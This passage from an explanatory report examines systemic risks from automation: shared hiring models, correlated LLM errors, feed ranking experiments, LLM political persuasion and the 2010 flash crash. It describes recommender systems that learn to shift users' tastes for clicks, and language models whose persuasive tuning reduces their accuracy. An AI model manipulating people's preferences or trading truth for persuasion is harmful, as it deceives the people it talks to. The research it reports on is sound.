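| This firm uses its own model | 45.5% | 40.3% |
| This firm uses the vendor's model | 55.3% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the vendor's model, whatever the other firm does. But if both firms choose it, each has a 42.5% chance of hiring her, compared with 45.5% if both had kept their own models. The chance that either firm hires her falls from 91% to 85%, because the second firm can no longer catch the first firm's mistake.

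Models can form a monoculture without being identical. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues proposed that decision-makers who share components, such as training data, will tend to reject the same individuals. In their tests, sharing training data reliably had this effect. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects that depended a good deal on how it was adapted.

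### How often different models make the same mistake

Language models now come from many companies, but when two of them get a question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports this for two large sets of exam questions. In one set, each question had three wrong options, so two models that both erred at random would agree a third of the time. Pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60% of the time on average when both were wrong. In a harder set with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

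Models from the same company had more errors in common. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies. This weakens the hope that competition will provide variety, since most buyers want the accurate models.

Later tests on other tasks also found high agreement between models. On a benchmark of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell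 together perfectly. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

Post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, might also make models agree more. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten freely available models before and after this stage. They gave the models pairs of invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, and varied names and graduation dates to signal race, gender and age. The share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. The share after post-training ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because post-training made most of the models less favourable to older applicants.

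Post-training also made the models better at matching applicants' skills to the job, so part of the new agreement was about who was qualified. The models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and the strongest commercial systems may behave differently.

A more general problem with all these figures is that two separate models will tend to fail on the same questions if some questions are harder than others. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kind of exam data that Kim and colleagues had used, but estimated each question's difficulty and adjusted for it. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

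That doesn't settle the matter either, because the only evidence of a question's difficulty was how many models got it wrong. A question would look hard if all the models shared a misconception about it. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost unrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training data. The similarity appeared only after the researchers added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. Every measurement of monoculture therefore depends on a judgement about how much agreement would be normal.

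When every employer rejects an applicant, it hardly matters to her whether the models share a misconception or her case is just difficult to assess, but the remedy depends on which it is. Buying from a different vendor could help with a shared misconception, whereas assessing a difficult case requires more information about the applicant.

### Rejection in real hiring

The best evidence from actual decisions comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. Its models compared each applicant's play with that of current employees in the same job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The models recommended against 41.8% of applications, which generally meant rejection before any recruiter looked at them.

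Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation. If every position had the average rejection rate and the decisions were independent, the figure would be about 0.016%. This comparison is crude because some jobs are much harder to get than others, but the researchers allowed for that and still found significantly more applicants rejected for every position than chance would produce. One reason is that an applicant's game results stayed on file for 330 days, so each new employer judged the same performance.

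The researchers also asked pymetrics to run about 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only for jobs related to the ones they had actually chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. For most applicants, one vendor's dominance made the search longer and more discouraging but did not shut them out of the market. Someone with the time and money for only ten applications might not be able to tell a longer search from being shut out.

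For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Total rejection was about as common as it would be if the decisions were independent. This isn't a clean comparison of people and machines, because the experimenters had designed the applications to be about equally attractive, which left employers with little to agree about, and some of the firms probably used screening software themselves.

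### Are human decisions any better?

A common reply is that people are biased and inconsistent too, and a flawed model may still be an improvement. The evidence for this is quite good. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied New York City judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. They trained a model to predict who would fail to return to court, then simulated what would have happened if the judges had followed it.

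Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers got around this by comparing lenient and stricter judges who see similar cases. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, used the model to pick which of them to jail as well, and compared the result with that of stricter judges. By their estimate, following the model could have cut missed court appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% with no more missed appearances. The judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest.

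This is a strong argument against assuming that human judgement is safer. But the objection to monoculture is about who bears the errors, not how many there are. In the ten-employer example, a shared model with half the error rate of the separate recruiters would still shut one good applicant in ten out of all ten jobs, compared with one in ten million under the separate recruiters.

The one-in-ten-million figure is too low, though, because human recruiters share prejudices and read the same CVs. If 2% of good applicants have something on their CV that makes every recruiter reject them, such as a long gap in employment, then at least 2% are shut out even without the software. The shared model, which shuts out 20%, is about ten times worse than that, instead of two million times worse. That's still bad, but the size of the harm depends heavily on how similar human errors already are, and few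 studies measure this.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) questions whether a shared model shuts out more people. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without work whether the employers use one ranking or ninety. Once the first firm has hired the top candidate, the next firm moves down the same list, so one rejection doesn't imply rejection by everyone. The ten-employer example assumes that firms keep rejecting good people instead of filling their vacancies.

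A simulation by Kim and colleagues supports part of this reply. When each firm had one post to fill, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better under a single shared model than under varied ones, since they tended to receive several offers and could choose. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of a job under the shared model, but multiplied it by about seven when firms chose at random. People who can't apply widely may therefore be at less of a disadvantage under a shared model.

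The argument works for jobs because their number is more or less fixed, but there is no similar limit on how many benefit claimants an error can harm. Robodebt could send a demand to every person whose earnings varied during the year, without sparing anyone else. Claimants also can't turn to another welfare agency. A national benefits system is a monoculture even if it runs on paper, and software only makes its errors quicker and more uniform. Essential services with a single provider therefore seem a greater worry than hiring, the field that most of the research has studied.

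Hedden and Raghavan also argue in favour of shared models that discrimination should be easier to find and remove when one ranking produces all the outcomes. For example, changing one label in the health-cost software from the previous section removed most of the measured bias in the maker's own data. Robodebt also had a single defect, and the government could stop it for everyone at once. By contrast, retraining thousands of prejudiced recruiters would take years and might not work.

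But a uniform error is easy to fix only after somebody with authority admits it. The Australian government already had the warning in 2014. Finding the error also takes independent evidence, as it did in the health-cost case, and if every institution uses the same model, there may be no second opinion. Oversight and appeals may or may not reliably fill that gap. The danger to civilisation depends at least as much on how quickly an error is corrected as on how many people it affects, because an error that harms millions for a week is usually easier to recover from than one that lasts a decade.

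### The Emirates' plan for government by agents

The United Arab Emirates intends to automate far more of its government than Australia, Arkansas or the Netherlands did. In April 2026, the government announced that within two years it would move half of its sectors, services and operations to "agentic AI", software that carries out a series of steps with little or no human involvement (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister, described the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and said the government would assess ministers partly on how quickly they adopted it. This gives ministers a reason to automate before they have tested the results properly.

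The first agents, launched in May, had more modest duties. They check data for tax audits, help purchasing teams, find information for customer-service staff and manage technical support, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). WAM, the state news agency, reported in *Al Gergawi* (2026) that the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs was running about 140 AI assistants by then.

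On 25 November 2026, the UAE cabinet approved a formal strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which federal bodies can build and share agents. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) is the official account. The platform should make agents cheaper to build, and a central team could correct a faulty component once for everybody. Until then, that component could misapply a rule in several ministries at once, whereas the Dutch and Australian failures each stayed within one area of government.

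The strategy's target is for half of operations, services and procedures to use models "supported by" agentic AI. This wording is looser than April's, and an assistant for human officials might satisfy it. The cabinet also wants to improve the quality and accuracy of government work by 90%, but it has not published how it will measure this. Mira, an assistant meant to let people use government services in their own language, is due in March 2027. The official account gives no figure for the share of services that agents already run, and two days later WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (2026) still described the 50% as a target.

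## Ranking systems and what the public comes to believe

Robodebt and the Dutch benefit recoveries ended because lawyers, journalists and an ombudsman eventually convinced enough people that something was wrong. This kind of correction works only if true warnings reach the public and the public believes them. Much of what people hear about politics, health and war now comes through recommender systems, which choose and order what each user sees. Some researchers fear that these systems leave societies less able to recognise and respond to threats.

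### How a feed is put in order

When someone opens a social network, the software first gathers candidate posts. Twitter (now X) explained in 2023 that it picked about 1,500 from a pool of hundreds of millions, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed and half from strangers. Next, a model predicts how likely the user is to react to each candidate in various ways, such as liking it, replying to it or asking to see less of the same. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

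score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Here *p*₁ might be the probability of a like and *w*₁ the value the company puts on a like. A complaint has a negative weight. The software then sorts the posts by score, applies a few extra rules (such as not showing too many posts in a row from one account) and inserts the adverts.

The probabilities come from machine learning, but the company's staff choose the weights. The table shows three posts with invented probabilities.

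| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts the same as a like | Score if a reply counts ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 30% | 1% | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| News that a flood barrier needs repair | 20% | 3% | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| An insult aimed at the other party | 8% | 6% | 0.14 | 0.68 |

Changing one weight reverses the order, although the user and the posts are the same. Any weight below 4 puts the photo first and the insult last, and any weight above 5 does the opposite. A company can reasonably favour replies because people who get them tend to come back, and end up promoting insults without meaning to. In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like.

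Some critics would go back to showing the newest posts first. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* points out that this is also an algorithm, which favours whoever posts most often. A day's worth of casual posts would push a careful article that took a month to write far down the feed.

### When a society can't act on a warning

*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) calls a society epistemically secure if it can protect the processes by which people get reliable information and judge it. It argues that a democracy needs these processes to coordinate its response to a pandemic or to climate change. According to a summary of the report, the trends it describes include competition for attention, which leads people to sacrifice truth for whatever gets noticed, and the easy formation of close-knit groups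 that reject whatever challenges them. In *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (The Star, 2022), one of the report's authors added that people might know how to save the world and still fail to do it because too few of them trusted the information.

Public opinion can matter a great deal when a response needs a minimum number of people to take part. Suppose each person with a disease would infect three others if nobody were immune, and a vaccine blocks transmission completely. If 70% of people accept the vaccine, each case leads to 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 new cases and the outbreak shrinks. If only 65% accept it, each case leads to 1.05 new cases and the outbreak grows. The same five-point drop from 85% to 80% would leave the outbreak shrinking.

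The 2020 report relied on workshops in which experts worked through invented crises, and Demos, a British think tank, later ran a similar project with the Alan Turing Institute. Such exercises can show how a response might fail, but not how often it would or how much of the failure would be due to ranking. International Security Journal's *Exploring epistemic security* makes the case for worry, but first concedes a strong counterpoint, that good information has never been easier to reach. A village doctor can now read the latest guidance within minutes of its release, though whether people take in the information available to them remains an open question.

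*Stewardship of global collective behavior* (Bak-Coleman, Alfano and colleagues, 2021) starts from the study of animal groups, where the behaviour of a flock or shoal depends on which animals respond to which. Social media changed the connections between billions of people within about two decades, and companies designed the new ones to hold attention. The paper warns that complex systems often absorb disturbances up to a point and then change in ways that are "catastrophic, sudden, and often irreversible", a phrase quoted in the University of Washington's *Communication technology, study of collective behavior must be ‘crisis discipline,’ researchers argue* (2021). It calls for the study of collective behaviour to become a "crisis discipline" like conservation biology, whose practitioners have to act before they fully understand the system.

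When two other scientists called for an immediate reduction in the scale of online networks, Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom (2021) answered in *Reply to Cheong and Jones* that a hasty restructuring could itself set off a cascade of failures, and that there was no reason to expect it to reduce "the long tail of existential risk". They also doubted that it would be enough for scientists to speak up more loudly, since an unusually united message about COVID-19 had failed to sway many politicians and much of the public.

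This argument treats ranking systems as a risk factor, and it is weakest on how much they contribute. By October 2021, Portugal had fully vaccinated about 85% of its population and the United States less than 60%, although people in both countries used Facebook. The feeds may still have done damage in both places, but most of a gap that wide must be due to something other than the software, such as party politics or trust in doctors.

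### Recommenders that change their users' tastes

A ranking system can get more clicks by finding what a user already likes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that it can also do so by changing what the user likes. People with extreme and settled tastes are easier to predict, so a system that learns from clicks over a long period may learn to move users toward such tastes.

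An example with invented figures shows why the period over which a system maximises clicks matters. A reader clicks on 30% of calm posts and 20% of angry ones, but each angry post she sees raises her chance of clicking on the next by one percentage point, up to a limit of 60%. A system that maximises only the chance of the next click will keep showing her calm posts and get about 30 clicks per hundred. A system that maximises clicks over a hundred posts will show her angry ones, getting fewer clicks on the first ten but about 52 in total. By then her tastes have changed, and the angry feed accurately reflects what she wants.

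The planning system only has to try different sequences and keep those with higher totals, which doesn't require anything close to human-level intelligence. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes testing this method on live YouTube traffic, using a recommender trained by trial and error.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, proposed a way to detect how a recommender system would shift users' preferences before a company releases it. They train a model to estimate how preferences would develop under the recommender, then compare the result with shifts they consider safe. Their benchmarks include the user's original preferences and the preferences she would develop if the recommendations were random. They also penalise recommenders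 for moving preferences away from these benchmarks. In their tests, the penalised recommenders stayed significantly closer to safe shifts than the others.

Those tests used simulated users, whose true preferences the researchers could look up, which is impossible with real people. People's tastes also change for good reasons, as when someone discovers jazz. The tests therefore show that a recommender can learn to shift preferences if they respond in the way the simulation assumes. Experiments on real feeds are needed to measure how strongly real preferences respond.

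### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

The largest set of experiments took place around the American presidential election of 2020. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics, who controlled the analysis. Meta had no right to block the results. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of replacing the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of showing people about a third fewer posts from friends, pages and groups of their own political leaning. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) tested the effect of removing all reshared posts.

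The project also tested changes other than ranking. In *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, people deactivated their accounts, and in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, researchers hid political adverts. All five experiments measured affective polarisation, or how much people dislike supporters of the other party.

| Change | Participants | Length | Affective polarisation |
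|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,400 on Facebook and 21,400 on Instagram | 3 months | No significant change |
| A third less from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | No measurable change |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | 3 months | No detectable change |
| Account deactivated | About 19,900 on Facebook and 15,600 on Instagram | 6 weeks | Close to zero |
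| No political adverts | 36,906 on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram | 6 weeks | No detectable change |

Nyhan and colleagues' results were precise enough to rule out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction on each of eight attitudes. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. According to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, one of the researchers' hypotheses was that a chronological feed would reduce polarisation, so they had not set out to clear the platforms.

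CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by a research centre at New York University, reports that in the chronological version of Facebook, posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8%, from 2.6% of the feed, while uncivil posts fell by 43%, from 3.2%. Facebook's ranking had apparently been showing people less untrustworthy news but more incivility, so it is hard to call it simply good or bad for public knowledge. People who saw no reshared posts saw less political news and knew less about current events. People who left Facebook also seem to have known less general news, though they may have believed fewer online falsehoods.

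The effects may have been small partly because politics was a small part of what people saw. Political posts made up 6.9% of the median American user's Facebook feed. Half of everything the median user saw came from like-minded sources and about 15% from sources on the other side, but only one user in five got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources.

The study may also have made Meta's ordinary ranking look less harmful than it was in ordinary months. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the company had made emergency changes around the election to reduce unreliable news. The comparison group therefore saw less unreliable news than usual.

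### Two experiments on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested specific content instead of the whole ranking system, without the platform's cooperation. *Science* published the work in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feed. A language model scored each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. The extension treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features.

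The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension left everyone's feed unchanged for the first three. For the next week, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of some of the 1,256 people who completed the study and added extra ones to the feeds of others. Two control groups kept their normal feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness also moved in the expected directions while people were scrolling, but Piccardi and colleagues found no significant emotional effect the day after the experiment.

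They compare two degrees to about three years of the usual rise in American partisan hostility. But the plausible range for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the last survey came one day after the treatment ended. The effect can't keep growing at the same rate, because at two degrees a week anybody would reach the end of the scale within a year. It might level off at three degrees or at fifteen, or disappear within a fortnight. All the participants were partisans who saw at least a certain amount of politics, which made an effect easier to detect but makes the results a poor basis for estimating the national average.

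The intervention was designed to be mild. "We didn't remove anything," one of the researchers, Chenyan Jia, told Northeastern University, where she works. The intervention made no significant difference to how much people used X or reacted to posts, so a company might be able to do the same without losing much business, although a larger study could still find a small drop in use or reactions.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied X's own ranking by randomly assigning 4,965 active American users to the ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About three quarters had already been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the ranking on and switching it off.

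Switching from a chronological feed to a ranked one moved people's opinions to the right. People who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, than people who stayed with the chronological feed. They were also 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect, and neither change affected partisanship or affective polarisation.

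The most likely explanation is that people started to follow accounts the ranking had shown them, especially those of conservative activists. These accounts stay in a user's feed after she switches back to chronological order. Gauthier and colleagues also found that X's ranking showed posts by news organisations 58% less often than the chronological feed did and posts by political activists 27% more often.

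A null result from switching off a ranked feed therefore doesn't show that the feed had no influence. In the 2020 experiment, Guess and colleagues switched off the ranked feed for people who had been using it, possibly for years. If ranking influences people mainly by shaping whom they follow, that influence would remain after the switch and the experiment would not detect it.

There are also reasons for caution about the 2026 paper. Only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it against the default, so they may respond differently from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The effect also seems to come from Republicans and independents, as Democrats barely moved. And a shift to the right, like a shift to the left, isn't in itself damage to a society's judgement. The more important finding for civilisational risk is that a private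 company's ranking can change opinion about a war, in a direction that depends partly on the company's owner, and that switching the ranking off doesn't reverse the change.

### From individuals to a whole society

Experiments that change some people's feeds compare them with other people in the same society. If a woman in Ohio switches to a chronological feed, her brother, her local newspaper and her senator carry on as before, and whatever ranked feeds have done to them still affects her. For example, a senator who has learned that insults spread well will insult people on television too. The experiment can't detect these effects because they reach both groups.

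A toy calculation gives some idea of how large this hidden part would have to be. Let *d* be the direct effect of a person's own feed, and suppose each person also takes on a share *s* of the average change in everybody else. If everyone's feed changes, the average total change *m* satisfies *m* = *d* + *sm*, so

*m* = *d* / (1 − *s*).

An experiment on scattered individuals measures only the direct effect, *d*. Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* puts the effect on affective polarisation in the 2020 feed experiments at less than 0.03 standard deviations, against a nationwide rise of 1.1. If *d* is 0.03, the spillover, *s*, would have to be about 0.97 for social media to account for all of that rise, which is hard to believe. But if years of exposure have a direct effect ten times as large as the one measured over a few weeks, *s* would need to be only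 about 0.73. If social media also caused only a tenth of the rise, no spillover would be needed. The experiments make it unlikely that social media caused all of the rise, but a wide range of smaller effects remains possible.

The institute's researcher concluded that the experiments were too small to test whether social media had contributed substantially to polarisation, but that there were other reasons to doubt that it had. One is that polarisation has not risen everywhere. In *Cross-country trends in affective polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2024) compared twelve rich countries over four decades and found that affective polarisation rose fastest in the United States and fell in several others, including Germany and Sweden, where people also use Facebook. This is evidence against the idea that feeds polarise every society they reach, but they might still do so where politics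 is already a contest between two hostile camps.

These studies also measured something different from what Seger and colleagues worry about. Disliking the other party is different from refusing to believe an evacuation order. The measures closest to epistemic security were news knowledge and belief in false claims, and even these concerned ordinary election news. Researchers can't ethically create an emergency to test whether people with a certain feed respond worse, so the best evidence will probably come from comparing how people with different feeds respond to real disasters, which would require data from the platforms.

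### How much harm does misinformation do?

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), Budak, Nyhan and colleagues argue that public debate has exaggerated the problem. A figure such as "100 million views" may sound huge but be a tiny share of everything people saw that month. They read the research as showing that the average person sees little false or inflammatory content. Most of it goes to a small fringe who already want it and often look for it, so algorithms are less responsible than people suppose. They add that many claims that social media causes polarisation and other social problems rest on correlations.

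They don't conclude that platforms are harmless. They recommend concentrating on the extremes, where consumption is highest and violence most likely, and stress that most of the evidence comes from North America and western Europe. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* gives a further reason for scepticism: platforms profit from the idea of all-powerful algorithms. Advertisers pay for influence, so a company has little reason to deny having it. Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that used Facebook data in the 2016 election, wanted its customers to believe that it could sway undecided voters.

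Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024) replied in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*. One of their examples is the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 American election, which contributed to the attack on the Capitol and which a large part of one party still believed years later. Even if average exposure to misinformation is low, a small group that believes it can still attack a parliament. The example is strong evidence that a falsehood can endanger a democracy. It is much weaker evidence about ranking systems, because the claim came from the sitting president and received constant television coverage.

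A more technical reply concerns which stories to count. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) combined experiments on how headlines affect people's willingness to be vaccinated with data on how many Americans saw each one in early 2021. They estimated that stories fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines lowered them by 2.28 points, or 46 times as much. The most viewed of the unflagged stories was a true report in a mainstream newspaper about a doctor who had died two weeks after his vaccination. It said that officials were investigating and didn't claim that the vaccine had killed him.

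On this evidence, both sides are partly right. Outright falsehoods had little effect because few people saw them, as Budak and colleagues would expect. But if the estimate is correct, misleading true stories had a much larger effect, and a system that ranks stories by reactions does not distinguish them from useful ones. As in the earlier example, a loss of 2.28 points would hardly matter unless a country was just above the vaccination level needed to stop an outbreak. The figure is a modelled change in whether people intended to get vaccinated, not a measure of how many refused.

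### Persuasion by language models

A feed can only choose among existing posts, but a language model can write a new argument for each reader and answer their objections. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Participants stated their opinion before and after a conversation in which a model tried to change it. Further training for persuasion raised a model's effect by as much as 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to personal details about the listener made less difference.

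Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, roughly two fifths of the original effect remained.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran a similar study before real elections. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the models moved supporters of the opposing candidate by about 10 points. These effects are larger than those of most political advertising.

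Machine persuasion can also help people get things right. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a model discuss a conspiracy theory with people who believed it. Participants' belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect persisted two months later. Whether machine persuasion weakens a society's judgement therefore depends on who instructs the model and whether anyone checks its claims.

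Nobody has shown that persuasion by a language model decided an election or changed how a country handled an emergency. People in these experiments had agreed to talk to the machine, usually for payment, and no rival was arguing back. A campaign would first have to get voters to listen. Suppose an election with 10 million voters has a margin of two percentage points, or 200,000 votes, and a conversation changes the vote of one opponent in 25. The losing side needs 100,000 people to switch, which takes 2.5 million conversations with the other side's supporters. Few campaigns could arrange that many, but a company whose assistant half the country consults every day would already have access to these voters.

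The nearest real case involved a social media feed rather than a chatbot. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after the intelligence services reported a coordinated campaign on TikTok in favour of Călin Georgescu, who had come first after trailing badly in the polls. The suspicion that a ranking system had been manipulated was enough to cancel a national vote, even though the court didn't establish how many votes the campaign had changed. Romania held the election again the following May.

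## Automated markets and shared infrastructure

Romania's constitutional court had nearly two weeks after the first round of the election to decide what to do, but a trading error can spread through thousands of share prices in a few minutes, and a blackout can cross a country in seconds. Markets and power grids are tightly coupled, which means their parts are linked so directly, or affect each other so quickly, that a failure spreads before people can step in. Tight coupling played a large part in the best-known accidents in automated trading, which involved very little machine learning.

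### Why some accidents are "normal"

In *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow summarises a theory he developed after the partial meltdown of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The accident involved four failures, three of which had happened before. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together they produced readings that were correct and yet misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half of the core melted.

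Perrow argues that two properties make such accidents unavoidable. Interactive complexity means that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that steps can't wait, have to happen in a fixed order, and leave little slack in equipment or staff. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can at least understand its failure, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because a colleague can take an absent lecturer's class. Systems with both properties will occasionally have accidents that defeat every safeguard, which Perrow calls "normal" even though they may be very rare. He includes banking and finance among his examples, and thinks society should abandon, shrink or redesign the systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

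The main objection to Perrow is that he is too pessimistic about redesign. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) criticises him for considering only one engineering remedy, redundancy, such as a backup pump. The paper agrees with him that redundancy adds complexity and can backfire. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to a Michigan reactor for safety broke off and blocked the coolant. But engineers can also remove connections. Air traffic control is safe largely because it divides the sky into sectors, restricts handovers between them, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake.

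Perrow's own summary mentions the decoupling of air traffic, so the disagreement is partly about whether companies will pay for slack when tighter systems are cheaper to run. Hopkins makes a different criticism in *The limits of normal accident theory*, arguing that the theory covers very few accidents and defines its concepts too loosely to show which ones. Perrow himself denied, in *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), that the theory explained the financial crisis of 2008, which he blamed on people who knew what risks they were taking.

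The theory also doesn't imply that catastrophes are common. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the American government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None of them were, because conditions such as the wind or the surrounding population were different. Anyone who argues that automated systems will inevitably have accidents still has to explain why one of those accidents would become a catastrophe.

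### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote the official reconstruction, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. Much of the trading was in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m., waiting orders to buy it had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later, a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned.

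The company's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. The company had made a similar sale before, using both manual orders and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell in that earlier sale, compared with 20 minutes in this one.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
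| 2:32 | The fund's program starts to sell |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency firms sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have accumulated, and the E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The same firms pass contracts rapidly among themselves, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices stabilise, then begin to rise |
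| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at sensible prices |

High-frequency firms use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, and rarely hold more than three or four thousand E-Mini contracts. They bought many of the fund's first contracts, approached their usual limit and began to sell too. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200.

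The fund's program used trading volume as a proxy for the number of willing buyers. Under the 9% rule, it had to make roughly 2,400 more sales after 27,000 trades, although there was hardly any new demand. By then, buy orders had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

Other traders, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. This carried the fall into the stock market, where many firms' systems paused automatically because prices had moved so far. Pausing was a sensible precaution for each firm, but it removed buyers while prices were falling. Some orders were then matched with placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and shares changed hands for a penny or for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Even so, over 98% of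 the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their earlier price, and the main indices closed about 3% down.

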